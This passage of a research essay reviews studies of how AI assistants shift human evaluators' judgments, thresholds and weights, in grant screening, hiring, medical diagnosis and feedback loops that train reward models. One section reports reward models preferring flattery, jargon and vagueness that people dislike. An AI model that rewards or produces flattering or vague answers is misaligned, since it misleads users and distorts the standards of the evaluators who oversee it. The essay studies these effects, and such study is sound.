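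With GPT-4's advice, the screeners passed more of the applications that it recommended passing (top row of the table). If the advice had only raised their threshold, they would have passed fewer applications of every kind. They must have been responding to GPT-4's opinion of each application, either by deferring to it or by seeing the application more as GPT-4 did.

The last criterion, whether an application is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, complicates this because it is hardly a feature of the application at all. Judging it means deciding where the threshold should be. Screeners who accepted GPT-4's assessment on this criterion also accepted its threshold, at least for that application.

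That threshold was stricter than the screeners' own. GPT-4 passed 42% of the applications, compared with 68% for screeners without advice, 62% for those given recommendations and 57% for those also given reasons. The threshold partly reflected MIT Solve's standards, since the researchers had included examples of its past decisions in GPT-4's instructions and set the cut-off to suit the organisers, so screeners who moved toward GPT-4 also moved closer to what MIT Solve wanted.

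Expertise made little difference to how screeners responded to recommendations to fail: the 72 with ties to MIT Solve, such as staff and regular reviewers, responded much like the 156 students. The trial was planned for around 400 participants, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, so it may have been too small to detect a modest difference between the two groups.

### What written reasons add

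The researchers' view of whether the advice improved decisions has changed between versions of the paper. The 2025 conference version reported that both kinds of advice helped. In the 2026 version, as De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Innovating with Generative AI*, recommendations alone improved decisions, and the same recommendations with written reasons did not. (An early version had likewise found that screeners with bare recommendations did best at picking the applications that outside judges rated highly.)

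Seeing reasons for GPT-4's recommendations made screeners more likely to follow them, especially when the recommendation was to reject and especially on borderline applications. It did not make screeners better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the benchmark was an independent panel of experts, and that screeners who saw reasons rejected more applications that the panel would have let through. A "bad" recommendation here is therefore one that the panel disagreed with. The panel is a sensible benchmark, but it applies its own standard, and screeners might have had good grounds to differ from it on a question like whether an idea deserves a reviewer's time.

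Written reasons seem more likely than verdicts alone to change how someone interprets a criterion, since they explain why it does or doesn't apply. But De Freitas and colleagues say that screeners who received written reasons looked less closely at the applications. A screener who had learned GPT-4's interpretation of a criterion would still have to examine an application to apply it, so reading the reason instead looks more like deferring to GPT-4 than interpreting the criterion differently.

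The mouse-tracking data in the earlier version of the paper give a slightly different impression. When GPT-4 gave reasons for failing an application on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked 2.7 times as much had 33% higher odds of passing it anyway. Some may have checked the application and found that GPT-4 was wrong. Others may have disagreed from the start and looked for evidence to support their view.

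People can also agree with an AI's verdict without accepting its reasons. *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve's account of its own AI screening, looks at applications that both the AI and human reviewers failed. In 53% of these cases, the reviewers thought at least one of the AI's reasons was wrong. Most of the reasons they disputed concerned how well the idea fitted the challenge or how it used technology, which the screeners in the experiment had regarded as objective. Counting only matching verdicts would miss these disagreements over which criteria an application had failed.

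### Graders who overrode the AI

Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, found much more resistance. They worked with a Ghanaian non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in disadvantaged rural schools. Applicants answer six essay questions, and staff or former fellows grade each answer from 1 to 5 using a detailed rubric. Applicants who score a total of 18 or more are invited to an interview day.

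The experiment covered 697 applications. Graders first gave every answer their own grade. For randomly selected applications, they then saw a grade from a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and entered a final grade. For half of these applications, they also saw GPT-4's reasons.

GPT-4 graded answers an average of 0.71 points higher than people did. It used the organisation's rubric but interpreted it slightly differently. On the question about what makes an excellent education, the rubric gives a 3 to an answer that clearly defines one and shows a way to provide it. GPT-4's instructions added other signs of a 3, such as passion, adaptability and relevant personal experience. GPT-4 had extracted these from examples to make up for the training that human graders receive.

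When a grader's first grade differed from GPT-4's, the final grade still differed 80.6% of the time. Graders changed their grade in only 28.5% of these cases, usually by about a point. Compared with human grading, fully automated grading raised applicants' average total by 4.2 points, while giving human graders GPT-4's advice raised it by 0.7, about a sixth as much.

Several differences could explain why these graders resisted when the vaccine annotators did not. The graders had training, a detailed rubric and a grade already on record before they saw the AI's. Their five-point scale also let them move toward the AI's grade without matching it. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The graders' first grades may also not have been fully independent. Graders knew in advance which applications came with advice, and they spent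 about 10% less time on the answers in those applications before entering their own grade.

The graders were also more willing to lower their grades than to raise them. They revised 62% of the grades that were higher than GPT-4's, but only 23% of those that were lower. This resembles the MIT Solve result, in which the advice had more effect when GPT-4 recommended failing an application. People may find criticism more convincing than praise, perhaps because they worry about having missed a fault. Another explanation in this case is that GPT-4 usually gave higher grades than the graders did, so a human grade above GPT-4's was unusual and more likely to be a mistake that the grader was happy to correct.

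Resisting the AI did not lead to better hiring. The organisation eventually hired 14.9% of the applicants whom people graded without advice. The rate was about 11 percentage points higher when GPT-4's grades alone decided who got an interview, but it didn't rise significantly when people graded with GPT-4's advice. GPT-4's rate was higher partly because it let more applicants through to interviews, but its highest-ranked applicants were also more likely to receive offers than the human graders' highest-ranked applicants. The interviewers did not know who had graded the applications.

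### When a feature counts for more or less

None of these experiments estimated how much weight evaluators gave each criterion before and after using an AI. The hiring study comes closest, but the feature it examined, whether an AI had written the essay, was not in the rubric.

Detection software classified about 45% of the answers as AI-written. GPT-4 and the human graders both gave these answers higher grades than the others, but the human graders gave them a smaller advantage overall. At first, they favoured these answers about as much as GPT-4 did. As they graded more applications, they became more sceptical of such answers and roughly halved the advantage. They had no instructions to consider who or what had written an answer.

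In the earlier weighted sum, AI authorship (or something that went along with it) came to count for less in the graders' scores while GPT-4's treatment of it stayed the same, so the graders drifted away from the assistant. They also overrode GPT-4 more often on AI-written answers, mostly when they could see its reasons. Awuah and colleagues suggest that the reasons made it obvious that GPT-4's scoring didn't depend on who had written the essay.

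However, the graders may not have added a new criterion. AI-written answers tended to contain fewer specific details, and for the question about excellent education, only answers with specific examples could get the highest grade under the rubric. Graders who became better at recognising vague but polished writing would have marked these answers down just by applying the rubric more carefully. If so, they changed how they read an existing criterion or became more skilled at applying it.

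An assistant could also change how judges weigh criteria by making one of them more prominent. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant won't return to court, but there is usually no matching estimate of the harm of jailing someone who would have returned. Seeing the risk estimate might lead the judge to give risk more weight, even if the estimate is accurate and close to what the judge already believed. The vaccine, MIT Solve and hiring experiments can't test this, because each assistant gave its opinion on all of the criteria.

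The order in which people consider criteria can also affect what they choose. De Freitas and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Grumbach, Lane and von Krogh in which evaluators assessed the feasibility and novelty of ideas. Those who considered feasibility first chose ideas that were more innovative on average but varied less. Considering novelty first had the opposite effect. An assistant that always discusses feasibility first could therefore influence which ideas succeed without changing the rubric or recommending an idea. The effect may last only as long as the assistant sets the order, in which case the weight evaluators themselves give each criterion would not have changed.

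### Who follows suggestions

The averages in these studies hide large differences between people. Beck and colleagues designed their experiment, discussed earlier, partly to study such differences. They found that people accept more errors when correcting them takes work, and that people sceptical of AI catch more errors. Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

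Each participant checked ten suggestions. The researchers varied whether the first three were all correct or all wrong, whether participants had to correct the errors they found, and whether they could earn a bonus for good performance. The bonus had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI and automation, which they had described in a survey a week earlier, predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic did.

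An emissions figure is either right or wrong, so participants who accepted wrong ones made mistakes, but their standard may not have changed. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better because they were generally more careful. But the link between attitudes and compliance also appears in subjective work. At MIT Solve, screeners who trusted AI more were more likely to follow GPT-4's recommendations.

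If trust has the same effect on standards, an AI assistant could divide a team of evaluators. Suppose half of the members trust the AI and move 40% of the way toward its weights, while the other half don't move at all. The team's average would move 20% of the way, although no member moved by that amount. Members would also agree with each other less than before, and a manager might blame the rubric for the disagreement.

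### Newer models

The AI suggestions in the vaccine, MIT Solve and hiring experiments came from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, which are far weaker than the models available in late 2026. The 2026 version of the MIT Solve paper reanalyzes decisions people made in 2024.

Deferring to better models should do less harm where there is a right answer, because their suggestions are more often correct. Better models may also write more convincing reasons, which at MIT Solve had the most influence on the subjective criteria. But they won't necessarily interpret those criteria more as people do. A newer model might apply "Basing decisions on data" with perfect consistency and still count remarks that most people would leave out.

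## Do the changes remain when evaluators judge alone?

Some changes remain, at least in simple tasks and for a short time. People who have worked with a biased AI keep making the same kind of error it made for a while after researchers take it away. One clinician's decisions also changed over three years as she watched a model, although the model played no part in those decisions. There is no comparable evidence for essays, proposals or other open-ended work.

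Researchers have used two methods to test whether the changes remain. In one, people judge each item before seeing the AI's answer to it, so they can't copy that answer, but the AI is still there for the next item. In the other, researchers remove the AI altogether, which tests more directly whether the changes carry over.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

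To get a biased AI, the researchers had 50 people do the task alone and trained a neural network on their answers. These people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias that the network amplified to 65%.

Fifty other people then judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, were "more sad" for 50.7% of the first 50 of these sets and 61.4% of the last 50. The later figure is about three-quarters of the way from their 49.9% baseline to the AI's rate.

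The faces had not become sadder, so participants must have called some sets "more sad" that they would have called "more happy" earlier. They may have lowered their threshold for answering "more sad" or begun to read neutral expressions as sad, but the share of "more sad" answers can't show which.

Nobody told the participants whether the AI was right. If they believed it was better at the task than they were, they had good reason to learn from it, and Glickman and Sharot accept that learning its bias could be rational.

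Three more groups of 50 helped separate the effect of the AI's answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI. One group saw the AI's answers but thought they came from another person. The second saw people's answers but thought they came from an AI, and the third saw people's answers and knew they came from people.

| Answers shown | Label | Average rise in "more sad" first answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
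|---|---|---|---|
| AI's | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI's | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People's | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People's | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Both the answers and the label made a difference. The AI's answers were more biased than people's, which gave participants more bias to learn, and probably more consistent, which made the bias easier to learn. The label seems to have made participants take the answers more seriously.

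The last two columns also show that groups can follow advice about equally often yet change their own standards by different amounts. Participants who saw people's answers labeled as an AI's changed their answers almost as often as those who saw the real AI's answers. But their own first answers moved less than half as far, partly because the people whose answers they saw were only slightly biased. An employer who tracked only how often reviewers accept an AI's suggestions would see little difference between these two groups.

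### Learning from an accurate AI

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgment. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving from left to right. They used three algorithms for 30 displays each. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 percentage points too high, and one made errors of the same average size, but in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight the algorithm should get before they saw its answer.

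With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The effects were larger in follow-up experiments where people used only one algorithm for longer. Among the 50 people who used the biased algorithm, estimates became about 5 points too high, a fifth of the algorithm's bias. The 50 who used the accurate one reduced their average error by about 3.6 points.

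The order of the algorithms varied in the main experiment, so many participants had already used the biased algorithm when they started with one of the others. Yet their estimates with the other two were not significantly more biased than at the start. Perhaps a small bias fades, or people unlearn it, when they switch to a different algorithm, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

Participants didn't realise how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. They reported more influence from the accurate algorithm, although the researchers measured equal influence from both. Asking reviewers whether an AI has changed their standards could therefore miss a change.

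In one of the experiments, people made their final judgments after the AI's output was gone. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. White men appeared in 85% of these pictures. Afterwards, participants chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a comparison group that viewed abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The AI had given participants examples rather than advice, and they made their second choices soon after seeing them. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether any of the effects they found would last.

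### Repeating an AI's errors after it is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether an AI's influence lasts by switching the AI off partway through a task. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of made-up tissue samples, each with 2,500 dark and light cells. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light, though half of the participants had the colours reversed. Everyone practised the rule before starting.

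The simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but wrongly called every sample with 40% dark cells positive, an error that anyone who looked carefully could see. In the first experiment, 85 psychology students who had the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 0.7 for 84 students without advice. The other two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, also had a phase in which people who had used the AI worked alone. The table gives the error rates on the 40% samples.

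| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout (99 people) | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone (98 people) | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI (99 people) | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its errors when they judged alone. In experiment 2, a little under half of the extra errors carried over, and in experiment 3 most of them did. It isn't clear why the two experiments differ so much.

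In experiment 3, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made some mistakes, but noticing was not enough to protect them. Judging alone first did not help either. People who did so applied the rule correctly 93% of the time on the 40% samples, but then made as many errors with the AI as people who started with it.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had relied on the AI may have needed time to start examining the samples carefully again. Or they may have learned a new rule from its advice, under which a sample needed fewer dark cells to count as positive.

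The second explanation fits the results better. If people had just been slow to regain their concentration, their errors should have declined as they continued alone, but in experiment 3 they didn't. Careless people should also have made mistakes in both directions, but participants who had used the AI still classified about 99% of the samples with 60% dark cells correctly.

The researchers also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never judged. In experiment 2, people who had used the AI called 58% of these samples positive, while people who had not used it called 43% positive. In experiment 3, the figures were 74% and 53%. The people who had used the AI were applying something they had learned from it to a new kind of case, as an evaluator with a changed standard would.

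The error rates from experiment 3 give estimates of the threshold and sensitivity described earlier. The threshold, c, was about −0.1 for people who had never used the AI and −0.9 for people who had just stopped using it, so the second group was much readier to call a sample positive. Sensitivity, d′, differed less, at about 3.2 for the first group and 2.8 for the second. These estimates are rough because they come from group averages and some of the error rates are close to zero.

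Although Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can have long-term effects, participants in these experiments started judging alone in the same session. They also had no previous experience with the task.

### Medical students and doctors

A later experiment by Vicente and colleagues used a similar task with 86 medical students. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, report that students who had used the biased AI later got 26% of the critical samples wrong on their own, compared with 1% for students who hadn't. The students who had used the AI also called 76% of the evenly divided samples positive, the answer the AI's bias would suggest, compared with 39% for the others. On the samples where the AI had been right, they made almost no errors, while the others got about 2% wrong.

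Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single shift in threshold could explain both the improvement and the harm, since it would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. They don't rely on the original significance tests, because those tests treated each student's answers as independent of one another. Vicente and Matute have since used the task to study warnings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the carry-over.

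In another experiment, by Cabitza and Vicente, it is harder to tell whether an AI changed people's thresholds or taught them something. Medical students diagnosed simulated cases with AI support and then without it. Some cases depended on a diagnostic sign that nobody had told the students about. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results for 221 students in three groups.

| Support in the first phase | Later accuracy, hidden sign | Later accuracy, known signs | Later accuracy, all cases |
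|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | 48% | 78% | 65% |
| AI advice with its confidence | 46% | 80% | 66% |
| AI advice with feedback on each answer | 56% | 74% | 66% |

The original researchers concluded that students who got feedback had learned something about the hidden sign. But the correct answer was "positive" in every case that depended on the sign, so students who had only become more willing to answer "positive" would also have done better on those cases. They might well have done worse on some of the others, as the feedback group did. Overall accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The percentage of correct answers on the hidden-sign cases alone can't distinguish learning the sign from a lower threshold for answering "positive".

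An AI can also influence practising doctors. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, an AI wrongly classified some patients as more sensitive to a treatment than others. Doctors gave the treatment to those patients more often and judged it more effective for them, even when the patients' recoveries showed that it did nothing for anyone. The doctors still had the AI's classifications during the task, so the experiments don't show whether the influence would have continued without them.

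### A clinician who learned to predict a model

The longest-running example of a changed standard comes from The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. *When the Model Trains You* (Kwong et al., 2024) describes it, and *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* (Medical Xpress, 2024) gives the hospital's account.

Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner, runs a clinic that sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a kidney condition caused by a blockage in the urinary tract. She reads their ultrasound images for signs of a blockage that may need surgery. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted how severe each case was. The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers run a model on real patients but don't use its predictions in their care.

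Rickard gradually found that she could anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers call this "induced belief revision". They distinguish intuitions that clinicians gain by collecting and labelling data for a model from those they gain by seeing its inputs and outputs. Rickard could have gained both kinds.

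If the researchers are right, she changed her threshold for ordering a scan, or the weight she gave to different features of an ultrasound, without receiving advice on any case. The change also affected real decisions about patients over a much longer period than any experiment covered.

But this is one clinician with no control group. Three years of reading ultrasounds almost daily could have made her more confident about which children didn't need a scan. The mix of patients could also have changed. The hospital says that Rickard's practice had not changed in other ways, but only a comparison with similar clinicians who never saw the model could show how much of the fall was due to the model.

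The fall in scans also doesn't show that Rickard's standard moved toward the model's. To show that, we would need to compare her decisions with the model's predictions at the beginning and the end. She could predict the model's output, which suggests that she had learned its standard, but she may not have adopted it.

The quality of the model matters too. *The silent trial*, which apparently describes the same model, scores it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The first version scored 0.90 on old records but only 0.50 on new patients. Later versions scored 0.85 and 0.91. Clinicians would have learned nothing useful about new patients from the first version, but might have become better at their job by learning from a later one.

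The hospital considers the change beneficial because fewer children had an invasive procedure. That is plausible if the children who weren't scanned didn't need scans. The number of scans can't show whether they did, because it would also fall if the clinic were missing more obstructions.

Rickard's experience is also a problem for silent trials, which are partly meant to compare a model with ordinary care. The comparison is no longer fair if the people providing that care have learned from the model. The researchers suggest limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, particularly where one person provides most of the care.

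### Lost skill and changed standards

People may also judge differently after using an AI because they have lost skill. Someone who has lost skill is worse at finding what they are looking for, while someone whose standard has changed is looking for something different or requires more or less of the same thing.

One way to tell whether someone has overlooked something or now gives it less weight is to point it out to them. A doctor who overlooks a growth in a patient's colon will usually recognise it when a colleague points to it. A screener who now gives originality less weight can agree that proposal A is original and still reject it.

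*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of lost skill after AI use. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

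Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to the AI found fewer adenomas without it because they became less motivated and less focused. Finding fewer adenomas is naturally described as lost skill, since whether a growth is an adenoma does not depend on the doctor's opinion. But the suspected cause would be a loss of effort, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

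However, a change in threshold could also have contributed. Doctors who became less willing to remove small, doubtful bumps would find fewer adenomas without being any worse at recognising them. The detection rate can't rule this out because it doesn't measure how often doctors removed harmless tissue.

The earlier example of a rater checking AI answers shows why that count matters. The rater originally flagged 84% of faulty answers and 16% of sound ones. Suppose the rater now flags only 73% of the faulty answers:

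| Explanation | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill, same threshold | 73% | 27% |
| Same skill, higher threshold | 73% | 8% |

The rater catches the same number of errors in both cases, but makes over three times as many false accusations in the first. A company that counted only the errors caught could train the rater to spot errors when the rater had instead become too lenient.

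The Polish doctors' decline may also have had little to do with the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.

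*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had an AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

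| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. They seemed to keep some of the improvement afterwards, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for changes in the patients and other factors. Some of these doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting effect.

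Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm to unassisted work may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the AI completely. If so, evaluators who alternate between assisted and unassisted work might be more affected than those who give up the assistant completely.

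Other evidence also makes lasting deskilling look less certain. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they started using it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors and concluded that training with an AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study.

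Results outside medicine are also mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used an AI for reading comprehension questions later solved 76% of the problems without it, compared with 89% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems, which may reflect a loss of patience rather than ability. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the gains from using AI carried over to a follow-up exercise immediately after the assisted task, with no sign of harm.

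An AI can also change how confident people are. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident in their own judgments when they no longer had it. A grant screener affected this way might reject borderline proposals more readily, even if what they value in a proposal hasn't changed.

A changed standard may be harder to detect in an evaluator than lost skill. Lost skill produces mistakes, which tests with known answers can reveal, but an evaluator whose standard has changed may apply the new one carefully and consistently, and may even have become more skilled. An evaluator can also lose skill and change standards at the same time. A screener who stops assessing originality because the AI's critiques never mention it may get worse at recognising original work and also come to care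 less about it.

### How long changes last

Most of these experiments tested people in a single session. A few studies followed people for weeks or months after they used an AI, but none measured which criteria evaluators used or how they weighted them.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether claims were true over four weeks, with and without an AI to discuss them with. The AI improved their judgments while they used it, but their accuracy on new items they judged alone afterward fell by about 8 percentage points at each step of the study. Their accuracy before using the AI also fell, by about half as much. The researchers think fatigue or short-term dependence on the AI explains some of the difference. The study also had no comparison group, as *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out, so people who never used the AI might have declined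 as well.

A conversation with an AI can change beliefs for at least two months. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who firmly believed something false about psychology. At first, a personalised conversation with an AI weakened the false belief more than a textbook explanation did. Two months later, the belief was still weaker in both groups than among people who had talked to an AI about a neutral subject. Standards rest partly on beliefs. For example, a screener whom an AI has persuaded that projects with detailed budgets are more likely to succeed may keep giving budgets more weight when judging alone. But Corbett and Tangen's participants were correcting specific factual errors, and nobody asked them to evaluate anything.

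The randomised experiment outlined earlier would test for lasting carry-over if evaluators made their final judgments long after they stopped using the assistant. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes such a measure for fact-checking, called delayed unaided judgment, in which people assess claims on topics they haven't practised, months later and without the AI. Teachers could similarly mark essays on unfamiliar questions a term after losing access to an assistant. The closest evidence so far is Choi and colleagues' comparison of four experts, which found little sign of carry-over.

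Carry-over could be larger or smaller in open-ended work than in the experiments. A teacher who becomes too strict about structure gets no test result showing that the old standard was better, so the change may go uncorrected. Months of use also give an assistant more opportunity to influence someone than 300 sets of faces do. But experienced teachers have marked thousands of essays before using an AI, and they still hear from colleagues, students and external examiners. If those people haven't adopted the assistant's standard, they may pull the teacher back toward the old one.

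## What happens when assisted judgments train the next assistant?

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings, so if an assistant changes how people rate, the change can end up in the next assistant. Suppose reviewers work with an assistant that strongly favours completeness, and their own ratings shift a little that way. The developer trains a new assistant on those ratings, so it favours completeness too. The reviewers then work with the new assistant, and the developer collects their ratings again. Researchers have observed several parts of this loop separately, but they have studied the whole loop only in models.

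*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of loop in systems that recommend videos, products or routes. Users' choices provide the training data, and the trained system influences what users choose next. The paper also discusses a simulation by Ensign and colleagues of software that predicts where crime will occur. In the simulation, police went to the districts with the highest predictions and found more crime there because that was where they were patrolling. They fed their reports back into the software, which sent them to the same districts again. In time the simulated crime figures stopped resembling the historical ones. Reviewers whose assistant always mentions budgets would likewise find more budget problems, and the developer would conclude from their ratings that reviewers care about budgets.

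### How assisted ratings get into training data

The AI company Skywork has published an unusually clear example. It builds reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them and which developers use to train other models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a process the company still calls "human annotation", although annotators had help from AI in deciding which of two answers was better. For each pair, a language model first listed the qualities a user would want and wrote criteria for that comparison. The annotators checked and edited this material before using it. They could also consult search engines and leading AI assistants, but the rules forbade them to leave the decision entirely to an AI.

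Skywork used the annotators' labels in two main ways. The team kept whichever version of its reward model agreed with the labels best. It also gave the labels as examples to a group of language models, which labelled the data that the reward model learned from. After eight rounds, Skywork expanded the dataset to 26 million pairs without any more human labelling. If the AI-written criteria influenced the annotators, that influence spread to far more data than the annotators saw.

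It may have been slight, since the annotators could rewrite the criteria. AI help also probably made some labels more accurate, such as those that depended on whether code ran correctly. The example covers only half of the loop. To complete it, the annotators would next have to work with an assistant trained on their labels.

### A two-line model

A simple illustration shows where such a loop might end up. Let h be the weight that human evaluators give to a criterion and a the weight the AI gives it. In each round, the humans move a fraction p of the way toward the AI, and the AI moves a fraction q of the way toward the humans:

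next h = h + p(a − h)

next a = a + q(h − a)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap between them shrinks by the factor 1 − p − q each round. The quantity qh + pa never changes, because what the humans' move takes away from it, the AI's move puts back. When the gap has closed, h and a are equal, so both must have settled at

(q h₀ + p a₀) / (p + q)

where h₀ and a₀ are the starting weights.

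The earlier screener gives originality a weight of 0.5, and the AI gives it 0.2. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.3, the screener moves to 0.47 in the first round and the AI to 0.29. Their weights eventually converge at 0.425, fairly close to where the screener began. With p and q swapped, they converge at 0.275, much closer to the AI's starting point. The final standard is closer to the starting weight of whichever one changes more slowly.

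In practice, q depends on who trains the AI and what data they use. It is close to 1 for a company that trains each new assistant afresh on its own evaluators' latest ratings. It is practically zero for a teacher who uses a general chatbot, since one teacher's marks have no noticeable effect on the next version. With q at zero, the formula gives a₀, so the teacher would eventually move all the way to the chatbot's standard.

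These values of p and q are invented. The short experiments on carry-over give some idea of p in simple tasks, but outsiders usually can't estimate q because, as Pedreschi and colleagues point out, outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their systems on users' choices.

### When the AI exaggerates what it learns

The two-line model assumes that the AI learns people's standard accurately. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, though, the network amplified the slight bias in its training data, and reward models seem to do something similar.

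In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five features of AI answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They examined a sample of the data behind four reward models. Skywork later started from the same dataset in the work described above. When only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time.

The researchers then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, changing as little else as possible, and asked people and models which version was better. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. On average across the five features, people slightly disliked the added feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while a strong reward model liked it (+0.36). The people who judged the rewritten answers weren't the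 ones who had labelled the training data, so part of this gap could reflect differences between the two groups. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result for length, where training on human feedback greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers.

Exaggeration can make the loop run away. Suppose evaluators and an AI both start by giving length a weight of 0.10, but the AI always picks up 1.5 times the weight that the evaluators use:

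next a = a + q(1.5h − a)

With p at 0.1 and q at 0.3, the evaluators' weight reaches 0.18 after 20 rounds and the AI's reaches 0.25, and both keep growing. The evaluators and the AI agreed at the start, and nobody decided that length should count for more. In practice, something would presumably stop the growth, such as readers complaining about long answers.

### When the ratings were already assisted

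Another assumption of the model is that the AI learns from evaluators' unassisted judgments. If evaluators see the AI's suggestions while rating, their ratings mix their own standard with the AI's. Suppose the ratings lie two-thirds of the way from the evaluators' weight to the AI's. The gap between the ratings and the AI's weight is then only a third of the real gap, so q falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The screener and the AI now settle at 0.35 instead of 0.425 because the AI changes more slowly.

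Assisted ratings would also hide some of the disagreement, as they did in the vaccine study, so the developer would have little reason to correct the AI.

### Models of lock-in

The two-line model always ends in a compromise, but in the model from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a whole population can end up confident of something false.

In one model, an AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements of it. The AI combines the estimates that people report and announces the result. People then update their own estimates as if the announcement were independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI earlier. When they report their updated estimates, the AI counts the same evidence again.

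Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

The left side measures how strongly the AI's confidence comes back to it after passing through all the people. If it is above 1, that confidence grows with each pass until new measurements hardly matter, and errors in the early measurements become permanent. Otherwise, everyone converges on the truth. With 100 people, the left side is above 1 whenever both levels of trust exceed 0.1, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

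This result doesn't apply directly to an evaluator's weights, because we can't measure how much originality ought to count. It applies better to the factual beliefs behind the weights. If reviewers and their AI keep repeating to each other that proposals with detailed budgets succeed more often, they could all become sure of it without any new evidence.

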